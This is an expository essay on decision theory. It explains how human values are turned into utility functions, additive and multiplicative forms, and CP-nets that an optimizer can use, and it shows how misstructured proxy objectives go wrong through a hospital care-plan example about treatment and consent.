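# What is lost when human values are simplified so that an optimizer can maximize them

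## What does an optimizer need before it can act on human values?

An optimizer is any procedure that searches a range of possibilities for the one that scores highest on a given objective. A travel site that sorts flights by a score is a modest optimizer, and the training process that adjusts a language model until its answers score well is a far more powerful one. In both cases, somebody first had to turn what people want into an objective that a computer can store and use in its search. This nearly always means simplifying, because a complete record of what a person wants in every combination of circumstances is too large to collect. Decision analysts, computer scientists, health economists and philosophers have all studied simplified objectives, and their work bears on how much people lose when an optimizer pursues a simplified version of their values.

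### Outcomes and their worth

A care plan for a hospital patient might have three yes/no attributes: whether the patient receives a treatment, whether the patient has consented to it, and whether a companion is present. An attribute is one aspect of an outcome that someone may care about, and an outcome assigns a value to every attribute. In this example, treatment with consent is worth 10, consent alone 2, neither 0, and treatment without consent −10. A companion adds 3 in every case. The eight possible outcomes, from best to worst, are:

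| Treatment | Consent | Companion | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 10 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | No | Yes | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| No | No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | −7 |
| Yes | No | No | −10 |

Treatment adds 8 points to the plan's worth if the patient has consented and subtracts 10 if not. The companion adds 3 points regardless of anything else.

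The order of the rows is a preference ranking. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines such a ranking as an ordering that compares every pair of outcomes and allows ties. The last column is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

The sizes of the numbers start to matter when an action's results are uncertain. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give the standard rule, which is to prefer the action with the highest expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose 70% of patients would agree to the treatment and no companions are available. Asking first and treating only those who agree has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Treating everyone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. Adding a constant to every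 number in the table, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves every such comparison unchanged. A utility function over N outcomes therefore contains only N − 2 independent numbers, as Bacchus and Grove point out, or six for the care plan.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put the optimizer's task in a general form. An environment ρ attaches to each policy π a probability for every outcome o, and a reward function r gives each outcome a score. The optimizer selects the policy with the largest value of

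Σₒ ρ(o | π) r(o),

which is the care-plan calculation extended to any number of policies and outcomes. An optimizer therefore needs two things: knowledge of what its actions would bring about, and an objective. The former includes knowing which outcomes are feasible, meaning that some available action leads to them. If the patient refuses treatment, for example, the four rows with consent drop out of the table. Only the objective has to come from people's values.

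"Values" here means whatever makes outcomes better or worse by a person's own standards. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a true utility function to represent moral, aesthetic or prudential value. Researchers dispute whether any utility function can capture all of this. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), for example, argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equal.

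### How quickly outcomes multiply

Eight outcomes fit in a small table, but each additional yes/no attribute doubles the number of rows. Ten attributes give 1,024 outcomes, 20 give about a million, and 30 give about a billion. A realistic care plan could easily reach such numbers, since pain, side effects, cost, privacy, travel and the wishes of relatives may all matter, and most have more than two levels. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that this growth usually makes it infeasible to assess a person's preferences outcome by outcome.

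The task is difficult both because there are so many outcomes and because there are no shortcuts. If nothing is known about how a person's values fit together, knowing the worth of 1,048,575 outcomes doesn't help predict the worth of the last one. A few answers can be used to predict many others only if some regularity connects them.

### Storing, asking and searching

The growth in outcomes creates three costs, which are easy to run together: storing the objective, asking people for it, and finding its maximum.

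Storage is the least pressing of these at moderate sizes. A table for 30 yes/no attributes, at eight bytes per number, takes less than nine gigabytes and fits on a phone. At 60 attributes it would need about nine billion gigabytes. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) gives the usual standard for a better format, which is that its size should grow polynomially with the number of attributes. The size of an explicit list grows with the number of outcomes instead.

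Asking people for their preferences becomes impractical much sooner. Marklund and colleagues show that if a designer conveys preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must contain at least as many bits as the resulting objective carries about the designer's true preferences. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each outcome of a problem with 20 yes/no attributes is as likely to be acceptable as not, independently of all the others. An exact objective would then require 1,048,576 yes/no answers. A person who answered one question per second, day and night, would finish in 12 days. For 30 attributes, the same person would need 34 years, and the answers would still record only whether each outcome is acceptable, not how good or bad it is.

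*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a process in which rational agents communicate until they agree. The required communication can grow exponentially with the number of tasks and agents, and asking humans questions takes more resources in practice than asking AI systems. These bounds concern general cases. Values with a known and simple structure may require far less communication, which is a large part of the appeal of assuming such a structure.

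In this example from health economics, nearly all the work lies in asking people what they value. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire with five attributes (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression), each with five levels, so it distinguishes 5⁵ = 3,125 states of health. NICE, the body that judges whether treatments offer the health service in England value for money, uses a mathematical model called a value set to convert answers into a utility, which it then uses to estimate cost effectiveness. A computer can easily store 3,125 utilities and find the largest, but obtaining them from the public requires many interviews. For the value set that NICE has used since August 2026, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, collected direct valuations of only 102 states. Interviewers used time trade-off, which essentially means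 asking people how many years in full health would be worth as much as a longer period in a given state. ISPOR's summary of the study, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, reports that 1,200 adults each valued ten states. That is an average of about 118 valuations per state, and covering all 3,125 states equally well would have taken nearly 37,000 people.

A statistical model estimated the values of the remaining states. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) compared the new value set with an earlier one for England. Each set assigns fixed deductions to the levels of each attribute, and 20 deductions, four per attribute, generate the values of all 3,125 states. Across 7,169 survey respondents, the averages were almost identical, at 0.891 under the new set and 0.885 under the old. Among people who rated their own health as very bad, however, the average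 was 0.243 under the new set and 0.313 under the old. The two sets rest on different samples, interview tasks and models, so this gap does not show which is better. But for the sickest patients, the objective evidently depends a good deal on how researchers asked the questions and modelled the answers. Cheng and colleagues also report that critics have questioned whether there is adequate support for the assumptions used to extrapolate from a sampled subset of states.

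The remaining difficulty is finding the maximum. A computer that checked a billion outcomes per second would take about a second to check every combination of 30 yes/no attributes, 36 years for 60 attributes, and 38 million years for 80. Faster hardware helps little, since a machine twice as fast can handle only one more attribute in the same time.

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) uses the standard definition of a tractable problem, which is one where computing time grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description. Going from 20 attributes to 40 multiplies computing time by four if time grows with the square of the number of attributes, but by more than a million if time doubles with each added attribute. Camara proves, given widely held conjectures about which problems are hard for computers, that maximizing expected utility is intractable in general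 unless the utility function separates to a large degree into independent parts.

### What structure buys

A structural assumption can ease one of these difficulties and barely change another. It eases all three in the most favourable case, where the utility function is a sum of separate contributions, one per attribute, and no constraint ties the attributes together. Brafman and Domshlak show in *Preference Handling* that for n yes/no attributes such a function takes 2n numbers to specify, while an unstructured table takes 2ⁿ. With 30 attributes, that is 60 numbers instead of about a billion. The search is equally short, because the optimizer can choose the better value of each attribute without looking at the rest.

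If every pair of attributes interacts, a function over thirty attributes has to cover 435 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of values, so 1,740 numbers describe the whole function. Storing them is trivial, and asking for them is laborious but conceivable. Scoring an outcome only requires adding up 435 of them. Finding the best outcome can be much harder, because the right choice on one attribute depends on the choices on all the others. For the hardest functions of this form, every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Brafman and Domshlak point out that, for sums of overlapping terms in general, comparing two outcomes is easy and computing the optimal one is harder.

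An objective that can be stated in one sentence can still take a lot of computation to evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who assigns higher utility to road networks on which a travelling salesperson could visit every town within a certain total cost. Checking whether a large network meets this condition means solving a notoriously hard routing problem.

Most practical methods rely on one of three structural assumptions, each with an exact formal condition behind it. The additive assumption is that the worth of an outcome is the sum of separate contributions from its attributes. The conditional preference assumption is that a person's preference on one attribute depends on only a few others. The sparse interaction assumption is that utility is a sum of terms, each covering a small group of attributes, and that these groups overlap in a simple enough pattern for a computer to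 work through them piece by piece.

Analysts do not always check that an additive form fits before they use it. Boutilier and colleagues note that in some engineering design problems it is common to assume this form and simply ask users for the weights. Convenience is a good reason to try a simple form first, but it does not show that the form fits.

Suppose an analyst replaces the care plan's table with a sum in which treatment, consent and companionship each contribute a fixed number of points. The sum is a proxy objective, which the optimizer receives in place of the true utility function. If all three contributions are positive and every outcome is feasible, the optimizer picks the right plan, worth 13. But if a patient refuses treatment, treatment still adds points to the sum, so the optimizer treats the patient anyway, with a companion present. The result is worth −7, when a plan worth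 3 was available. The analyst could prevent this by making the contribution of treatment negative, but then the optimizer would withhold treatment from patients who want it, leaving them with 5 instead of 13. If the contribution is zero, the optimizer has no basis for choosing whether to treat.

The sum includes all three attributes but combines them in the wrong way, which makes it a misstructured objective that no choice of weights can repair. Neth describes the resulting dilemma between a true utility function that is too complicated to use and a proxy that eventually leads optimization astray. Simplifying the objective makes the search possible, but the search then returns the outcome that scores best on the simplified objective. A more thorough search would not help the patient who refused, because the optimizer has already found the plan with the highest sum.

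## When can the worth of an outcome be found by adding up its parts?

The sum was wrong for the care plan because the value of treatment depends on consent. The companion's three points caused no error because they are the same in every plan. Decision analysts explain the difference by distinguishing several kinds of independence between attributes, and they have proved which formula each kind permits. An objective that relies on a weak kind can rank guaranteed outcomes correctly but still rank gambles incorrectly.

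### Preferential, utility and additive independence

A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if outcomes that differ only in that group are ranked the same way whatever the fixed levels of the others. In the care plan, companionship is preferentially independent of treatment and consent, since a companion improves every plan. Treatment is not preferentially independent of consent, because it helps a patient who has agreed and harms one who has not. The relation can hold in only one direction. Consent is preferentially independent of treatment, because it improves the plan either way, adding 20 points with treatment and 2 without.

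Checking attributes one at a time can miss an interaction. Consent and companionship each improve every plan, but if a plan can include only one, the better choice depends on treatment. For a treated patient, consent without a companion is worth 10 and a companion without consent is worth −7, so consent is better. For an untreated patient, consent alone is worth 2 and a companion alone is worth 3, so the companion is better. The pair is therefore not preferentially independent of treatment, even though each member is. Mutual preferential independence is the stronger condition that every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, point out that the preferential independence of each single attribute is too weak to guarantee a sum.

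Utility independence extends the idea to gambles. A group of attributes is utility independent of the others if preferences among gambles on that group do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. A sure outcome is a gamble with a probability of 1, so utility independence implies preferential independence. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the attributes are how well a person can walk and how they get up to their flat, with these utilities:

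| Walking | Flat with a lift | Flat up four flights of stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 10 | 8 |
| A little | 8 | 2 |
| Not at all | 2 | 0 |

Walking better is an improvement in either flat, and having a lift is an improvement however well the person walks, so each attribute is preferentially independent of the other. A surgeon offers someone who can walk a little an operation that is equally likely to leave them walking freely or unable to walk. In the flat with a lift, the operation has an expected utility of 6 and declining it has a utility of 8. In the flat at the top of the stairs, the operation has an expected utility of 4 and declining it has a utility of 2. The person should decline the operation if they live in the flat with a lift and accept it if they live in the other, so walking is not utility independent of the flat.

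Additive independence is stronger still. It requires that preferences among gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute separately, not on how the attributes occur together. Bacchus and Grove give an example in which having both health and wealth has a utility of 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If health and wealth arrive together or not at all, with equal chances, it is 2.5. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so additive independence would require indifference between them, but this person prefers the second. Each attribute is still utility independent of the other, because the person prefers a higher chance of health whether rich or poor, and a higher chance of wealth whether healthy or not.

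### When a sum gives the right ranking

For choices without uncertainty, an objective only has to put outcomes in the right order. A ranking is additive if each attribute i has a scoring function vᵢ such that the person prefers outcome x to outcome y exactly when

v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) > v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ).

According to *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories* (Fishburn, 1977), the economist Gérard Debreu gave the first general conditions for adding up the worth of an outcome's parts in 1960. The main condition is mutual preferential independence among at least three attributes that affect the person's preferences. The technical conditions are that the person's ranking is complete, consistent and free of sudden jumps, that each attribute varies continuously, and that the person can compare every combination of levels. With n attributes there are 2ⁿ − 2 groups to check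 for independence, but W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that if two overlapping groups are independent, so are their union and their intersection. For ten attributes, it is therefore enough to check the nine pairs that contain one chosen attribute.

The theorem needs three attributes because preferential independence is too weak a condition when there are only two. Suppose someone thinks a home in Rome with a balcony is at least as good as one in Paris with a garden, and one in Paris with a terrace is at least as good as one in Oslo with a balcony. If their ranking is additive, both preferences are inequalities between sums. Adding these and cancelling Paris and the balcony shows that Rome with a terrace must be at least as good as Oslo with a garden. Preferential independence alone doesn't guarantee this result, so with two attributes the analyst has to assume the cancellation property separately.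 It follows from independence and the technical conditions when there are three.

Yes/no attributes do not vary continuously, so Debreu's theorem does not cover the care plan or anything like it. Fishburn notes that additivity over a finite set of outcomes requires more elaborate versions of the cancellation property. The requirement that people can compare every combination also matters, as Fishburn shows with a ranking of six outcomes. In his example, x, y and z are values of one attribute, and x is preferred to y, y to z and z to x, each at a different level of the other attribute. The ranking is orderly, but it passes the independence conditions only because the combinations that would reveal a conflict are missing. Abdellaoui and Gonzales reply that people can usually imagine and compare outcomes that never occur, which is often true of cars and flats.

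If a ranking is additive, an analyst can measure the scores without mentioning probabilities. Suppose a worker finds £32,000 a year with 20 days' holiday exactly as good as £30,000 with 25 days, and £35,000 with 20 days exactly as good as £32,000 with 25. Then the raises from £30,000 to £32,000 and from £32,000 to £35,000 are worth the same to the worker, because each makes up for losing the same five days. The analyst can extend the scale in steps of equal worth by asking more questions of this kind.

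Scores measured in this way can still mislead when there is uncertainty. In the example of the flats, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for walking and 1 point for a lift reproduces the ranking of all six outcomes, including the two ties. But an optimizer that treated these scores as utilities would be indifferent about the operation in both flats, although the person has a clear preference in each. The scores also don't necessarily show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) cites published applications that justify an additive function by mutual preferential independence alone, without stating the extra assumptions about strength of preference.

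### Formulas for gambles

*Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) introduced utility independence and derived formulas that include the additive one as a special case. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. So if health is utility independent of wealth, multiplying a poor person's utilities by some positive number and adding a constant must give a wealthy person's. Bacchus and Grove's example meets this condition, since doubling the poor person's 2 and 0 and adding 1 gives the wealthy person's 5 and 1. No positive multiplier and constant turn one of the two columns for the flats into the other.

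When the relation holds in both directions, the utility of two attributes must have the form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k k₁k₂u₁u₂,

where u, u₁ and u₂ all run from 0 to 1, k₁ and k₂ are the weights of the attributes, and k measures their interaction. For more attributes, if every group is utility independent of the rest, the formula becomes

1 + k u = (1 + k k₁u₁) × … × (1 + k kₙuₙ),

or simply u = k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ if k is zero. This is the multiplicative form, which Keeney and Howard Raiffa made standard in their 1976 textbook. An analyst does not have to test every group. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, shows that with three or more attributes it is enough to find one that is utility independent of all the others and forms a preferentially independent pair with each of them.

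On a scale where having both health and wealth is worth 1, health has a weight of 0.4 and wealth 0.2, so k is 5. The formula then gives 1 + 5 = (1 + 2) × (1 + 1). k is positive when the weights add up to less than 1, which means that the attributes are complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If the weights add up to more than 1, k is negative and the attributes are substitutes.

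The multiplicative form adds only one number to describe all the interactions, so every pair of attributes must interact in the same direction. It cannot represent a care plan in which consent interacts strongly with treatment and companionship interacts with nothing. It is also a problem when utility has no upper or lower bound. Fishburn and Keeney (1975) proved that in this case, under general independence assumptions, either the additive form holds or preferences over some attributes reverse.

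When outcomes are certain, an analyst can remove an interaction like the one between health and wealth by changing the scale. Taking logarithms turns a product of positive factors into a sum without changing the ranking. The interaction between treatment and consent cannot be removed this way, because removing consent reverses the ranking of treatment and no treatment, and no change of scale can undo a reversal.

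If each attribute is utility independent of the rest but larger groups may not be, the result is the multilinear form, which gives every combination of attributes its own coefficient. For three attributes it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

Ten attributes would need 1,023 coefficients. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that Keeney and Raiffa, among others, advise using only the additive and multiplicative forms for four or more attributes. This advice is meant to reduce the work of asking questions, and is not evidence that people's values become simpler as the number of attributes grows.

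### The coin-flip test

For gambles, a sum is correct exactly when additive independence holds, a result that goes back to Fishburn's work in the 1960s. The standard test uses two coin flips. One gives the best level of both attributes on heads and the worst level of both on tails. The other gives the best level of one attribute with the worst level of the other on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each attribute has an even chance of its best level in both flips. If utility is a sum, both flips have the expected utility

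½[u₁(best) + u₁(worst) + u₂(best) + u₂(worst)],

so the person must be indifferent between them, whatever the weights.

The converse also holds. Suppose the person is indifferent in every such comparison, for all pairs of levels. Choose any outcome (r₁, r₂) as a reference point and give it a utility of zero. The person is indifferent between a coin flip on (x₁, x₂) and (r₁, r₂) and a coin flip on (x₁, r₂) and (r₁, x₂), so u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, r₂) + u(r₁, x₂). Each term on the right varies with only one attribute, so utility is a sum of one-attribute functions. The argument works with only two attributes, which can be yes/no attributes.

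In the care plan, leave out the companion and compare treatment and consent. A coin flip between treatment with consent and neither has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A coin flip between treatment without consent and consent without treatment has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 2 = −4. No additive function can allow for this difference of 9 points. With t, c and p standing for treatment, consent and companion, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, the complete table of utilities is

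u = 2c − 10t + 18tc + 3p.

The 18 points that treatment and consent add jointly are twice the difference between the average values of the two coin flips. Companionship and consent pass the same test. For a treated patient, a coin flip between having both and having neither averages 13 and −10, which gives 1.5, and a coin flip between having only one and having only the other averages 10 and −7, which also gives 1.5.

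One comparison is enough to test additivity for two yes/no attributes in a given setting. For attributes with many levels, Abdellaoui and Gonzales recommend choosing three or four evenly spaced levels of each and testing the combinations. If mutual utility independence has already been established, a single indifference between levels that matter to the person is enough to show that k is zero. However, von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, found that people tended to prefer the more balanced gamble. Filko (2013), in *Momentous Choices*, also warns that direct tests of utility independence can create artificial support for it, because people simplify the task by ignoring whatever the options have in common.

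### What a sum makes cheap

The number of parameters in a sum grows only linearly with the number of attributes, and the questions that supply them are easier to answer. Abdellaoui and Gonzales illustrate this with computers. Choosing between two that differ only in brand is easier than choosing between two that also differ in processor, disk, screen, memory and price. With a sum, the analyst can ask questions close to the easier kind. For each attribute, the analyst asks which level, if guaranteed, would be as good as a coin flip between the best and worst levels. The analyst gives that level a utility of one half and uses similar questions to fill in the rest of the scale.

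To find the weight of health, the analyst asks what chance of being both healthy and wealthy, with neither as the alternative, would be as good as being healthy and poor for sure. In Bacchus and Grove's example, the answer is 40% for health, and the matching answer for wealth is 20%. These weights add up to 0.6, but an additive function needs weights that add up to 1, so the analyst can tell from the same questions that a sum does not fit. Keeney notes that the multiplicative form requires the same information as the additive one, which is a one-attribute function and a weight for each attribute.

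A sum also simplifies forecasting. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the optimizer needs only the probabilities for each attribute separately. With 30 yes/no attributes, it needs 30 probabilities for each policy, whereas an objective with interactions might require the probabilities of a billion combinations.

If any level of one attribute can be combined with any level of the others, the optimizer can also choose the best level of each attribute separately. This works even when the worth of an outcome is not a sum of its parts. It only requires each attribute to be preferentially independent of the rest, as in the example of the flats.

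Even when the worth of an outcome is the sum of its parts, constraints can make that sum hard to maximize. Suppose a hospital has £10 million to spend on equipment. A scanner costs £6 million and is worth 9 points, and two smaller machines cost £5 million each and are worth 7 points each. If the hospital starts with whatever offers the most points per pound, it buys the scanner and can't buy anything else with the remaining £4 million. The two smaller machines together are worth 14 points. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, and no known method solves every case of it exactly in polynomial time. The difficulty is mild, since fast methods can guarantee a result within 1% of the best, and it disappears if the hospital can buy fractions of a machine.

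### Restating the attributes

Decision analysts answer the objection that values interact by saying that the analyst may have chosen the wrong attributes. *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives* (Keeney, 1981) proposes first finding out why preferences on one objective depend on another, then dividing the attributes into components or transforming them into a new set with less dependence. According to a reader's summary of Keeney's later book *Value-Focused Thinking*, a failure of independence generally means that the analyst has overlooked a fundamental objective or has treated a means as an end.

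In one of the book's examples, a regulator dealing with carbon monoxide could try to reduce emissions, concentrations in the air, people's exposure or effects on health. Suppose an analyst scores policies on emissions and on the number of people living nearby. These attributes interact, since cutting a tonne of emissions matters more in a city than in a desert. If the analyst scores effects on health instead, the objective no longer needs to include this interaction. The interaction is part of how pollution causes harm, so it belongs in the optimizer's model of the world.

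The interaction in the care plan is harder to explain away, because unwanted treatment can be wrong even when it cures the patient. The simplest restatement would replace treatment and consent with a single yes/no attribute, "treatment with consent". This passes the coin-flip test against companionship only because it discards information. Treating a patient who refuses and leaving that patient alone both count as "no", so the optimizer treats outcomes worth −10 and 0 as equal. Fishburn warns that describing options by their attributes assumes that any two options with the same description are equally good, and he advises against taking that assumption lightly.

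A better restatement keeps consent and adds the attribute "treatment without consent". Treatment with consent scores 8, treatment without consent −10, consent 2 and a companion 3. Their sums reproduce all eight utilities exactly. If a patient refuses treatment, the optimizer now provides a companion and leaves the patient untreated, which is the right plan. The new attribute also looks like something people care about for its own sake, which fits Keeney's diagnosis of an overlooked objective.

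But the restatement has drawbacks. The four attributes have 16 combinations, of which only eight can occur, since nobody can receive a treatment both with and without consent. The optimizer has to be limited to those eight, and some of the coin flips that would test the new sum involve impossible outcomes. The number of attributes can also grow quickly, because any pair of the original attributes might need its own attribute, and larger groups may interact too. Merging attributes into one with more levels does not avoid this problem, because merging ten yes/no attributes produces one with 1,024 levels to value.

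The analyst also has to know about an interaction before restating it. The 18-point interaction between treatment and consent remains as the gap between the scores of 8 and −10, and somebody had to ask the patient about both. Restating lets an optimizer use a sum once people have described how their values interact, but it saves them little of the work of describing those interactions. Keeney's proposal is suitably modest on this point, since it is meant to reduce dependence rather than eliminate it.

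Keeney also suggests using different additive or multiplicative functions in different regions when no single function fits everywhere. This works well for the care plan, where the utility is 2 + 8t + 3p for patients who consent and −10t + 3p for patients who do not. Each formula is a plain sum, and the optimizer chooses between them just by checking whether the patient has consented.

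## What do conditional preferences make easy to compute, and what stays hard?

Splitting the care plan by consent works because of a weaker kind of independence. Once consent is fixed, the presence of a companion makes no difference to whether treatment is better than no treatment. Treatment is therefore conditionally preferentially independent of companionship given consent. In general, X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given Z if, at every fixed level z of Z,

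(x₁, y₁, z) ≽ (x₂, y₁, z) exactly when (x₁, y₂, z) ≽ (x₂, y₂, z),

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". X, Y and Z can each be one attribute or several, and together they cover all the attributes.

### A network for the care plan

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records many such relations in a directed graph. For each attribute, the analyst asks which other attributes affect the person's preference about it. These are its parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the attribute. The analyst then asks for the person's preference under every combination of the parents' levels. In the care plan, consent and companionship have no parents, and treatment has one parent, consent:

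| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | None | Yes over no |
| Companion | None | Yes over no |
| Treatment | Patient consents | Yes over no |
| Treatment | Patient does not consent | No over yes |

Each row compares plans that are otherwise alike. The second row means that adding a companion improves any given plan, not that every plan with a companion is better than every plan without one. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an illustration from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant a round table of similar height, wood and price.

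Specifying the whole network takes four answers, none of them a number. If each of 30 yes/no attributes has at most two parents, 120 answers are enough. This advantage disappears when the preference for an attribute depends on many others, because each additional parent doubles the number of answers needed for that attribute.

### Finding the best outcome

The optimizer finds the best outcome by setting each attribute after its parents, choosing the level preferred given the levels already chosen. In the care plan, it first sets consent and companion to yes. It then looks up the treatment row for patients who consent, and sets treatment to yes. This is the plan worth 13, which the optimizer found without being given any numbers.

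This sweep takes linear time, so doubling the number of attributes roughly doubles the work. The optimizer visits each attribute only once, reading one row of its table, because the preferred level of an attribute depends only on its parents, which are already set. The method requires an acyclic network, one in which no path of arrows leads from an attribute back to itself.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that the sweep finds the best outcome. In their proof, the sweep starts from any other outcome and changes one attribute at a time. Each change improves the outcome or leaves it as it was, and every starting point leads to the same final outcome, so no starting point can be better than that final outcome. For example, if the sweep starts from treatment with neither consent nor a companion, the plan's worth rises from −10 to 10 and then to 13.

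For a patient who refuses, the optimizer holds consent at no and works through the remaining attributes. It sets companion to yes, reads the other treatment row and selects no treatment. This gives the plan worth 3, the best available, whereas the sum with positive weights led to the plan worth −7. Holding some attributes fixed is normal in practice, since a hospital cannot choose whether a patient consents.

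Boutilier and colleagues describe software for viewing medical records that works the same way. A physician specifies preferences for how to display six items, including scans, a graph and notes, and some of these preferences depend on others. If a reader zooms in on part of a CT scan, the software holds that choice fixed and repeats the sweep, which changes how the X-ray and the notes appear.

### Comparing two outcomes

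Sometimes an optimizer needs to know which of two outcomes is better, even if neither is the best. The optimizer can read this directly from the tables only when the outcomes differ in a single attribute. Otherwise, it has to find a chain of changes from one outcome to the other, each of which improves one attribute according to the tables. For acyclic CP-nets, such a chain exists exactly when the final outcome is better than the first in every ranking that fits the tables.

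In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, someone choosing evening dress prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. They prefer a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. These preferences imply that a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is better than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt. We can prove this by starting with the second outfit and improving one garment at a time. We change the jacket to black, and then the shirt to white because the jacket and trousers no longer match. A search that began by changing the trousers to black would fail, because no later improvement could turn them white again.

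A large network can have many such dead ends. An attribute may also have to change back and forth several times to let its children change. If attributes can have any number of parents, some acyclic networks contain pairs of outcomes for which even the shortest chain is exponentially long.

How hard the search is depends on the shape of the network. In a directed tree, each attribute has at most one parent. In a polytree, an attribute can have more parents, but the network has no loops even if you ignore the direction of the arrows. The table below also uses three terms from complexity theory. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but no known method solves every case in polynomial time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,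 and computer scientists generally expect them to be harder than NP-complete problems. The last result in the table is Jérôme Lang's, as cited in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2009). The others are from Boutilier and colleagues' paper.

| Form of the preferences | Difficulty of comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Directed tree, yes/no attributes | On the order of n² steps for n attributes |
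| Polytree, yes/no attributes, limited number of parents | Polynomial |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes, yes/no attributes | NP-complete |
| Polynomially many directed paths between any two attributes, yes/no attributes | NP-complete |
| Acyclic CP-nets in general | NP-hard; Boutilier and colleagues left the exact class open |
| Any set of conditional "all else equal" statements | PSPACE-complete |

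Trees are easy because the search can work upwards from the bottom without guesswork, changing an attribute only when the change is needed to reach the target or to allow a change further down. Each of the n attributes changes at most n times, so the search takes at most about n² steps.

The fast method for trees can miss a valid chain when attributes have more than two levels. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (Yaman and desJardins, 2012) identifies a class of networks that avoids this problem. Its example is an online auctioneer who prefers higher prices when selling and lower prices when buying, and whose other preferences change only when the price crosses $50. The price can take 1,000 values, but the search needs to consider only two of them for each comparison, one from each side of $50. Comparing outcomes is then no harder than in a yes/no network of the same shape.

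### What the tables leave open

Some comparisons have no answer, however long the optimizer searches. The care plan's eight outcomes form 28 pairs, and the CP-net ranks 22 of them. One of the six unranked pairs is treatment with consent but no companion (worth 10) and treatment without consent but with a companion (worth −7). The tables show that consent and companionship are both good, but not which matters more. 14 rankings fit all four rows, and one of them puts every plan with a companion above every plan without one.

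An optimizer can quickly produce a ranking that fits an acyclic CP-net. Boutilier and colleagues give a method for ranking m outcomes over n variables whose running time grows with nm². They suggest using it to list products for a customer, where an arbitrary order among unranked products does little harm. In the care plan, the same method could rank forced treatment with a companion above treatment that the patient agreed to.

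These gaps matter most when a constraint rules out the outcome the sweep would have chosen. Suppose the hospital does not allow companions during treatment. An optimizer could still take the attributes in order and choose the best feasible level of each. If it considers companionship before treatment, it provides a companion and no treatment, a plan worth 5. If it considers treatment first, it reaches the plan worth 10. Both orders put parents before children, and the CP-net does not rank the two results. In larger problems, finding out which feasible outcomes are worse than others again requires difficult comparisons between them.

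*Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* fills some of these gaps by adding statements that one attribute matters more than another. The 2013 paper calls the result a TCP-net and shows how to use it to find optimal outcomes under constraints. The care plan would benefit from a statement that the right choice about treatment matters more than a companion, which is true for every patient because the right choice is worth 8 or 10 points and a companion is worth 3. No single ranking of consent and companionship holds for every patient, because which of them matters more depends on whether the patient is treated.

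Cycles can cause worse problems than gaps. Suppose Ann wants to visit the patient on the same day as Ben, but Ben wants to visit on a different day from Ann. If a planner puts both people's preferences about their own days into one network, it contains a cycle, because each person's preferred day depends on the other's. Whatever the arrangement, one of them would prefer to change days, and after four such changes they are back where they started, so no ranking of the arrangements can fit both people's preferences. If both want to visit on the same day, the network still has a cycle, but the preferences are consistent and there are two equally acceptable solutions.

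Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2013), in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, argue that people rarely need cycles of dependence between attributes, and that an analyst can often remove a cycle by merging its attributes. Every acyclic CP-net has at least one ranking that fits it. For arbitrary sets of conditional statements, Domshlak and colleagues show that it is NP-complete even to decide whether any outcome exists that no single change would improve.

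### Adding numbers

A CP-net also lacks the information needed for many decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat an unconscious patient who would consent with probability q. The expected utility is 10q − 10(1 − q) for treatment and 2q for no treatment, so treatment is better if q is above 10/18, or about 56%. The CP-net contains none of the numbers in this calculation, so the doctor can't use it to find this threshold.

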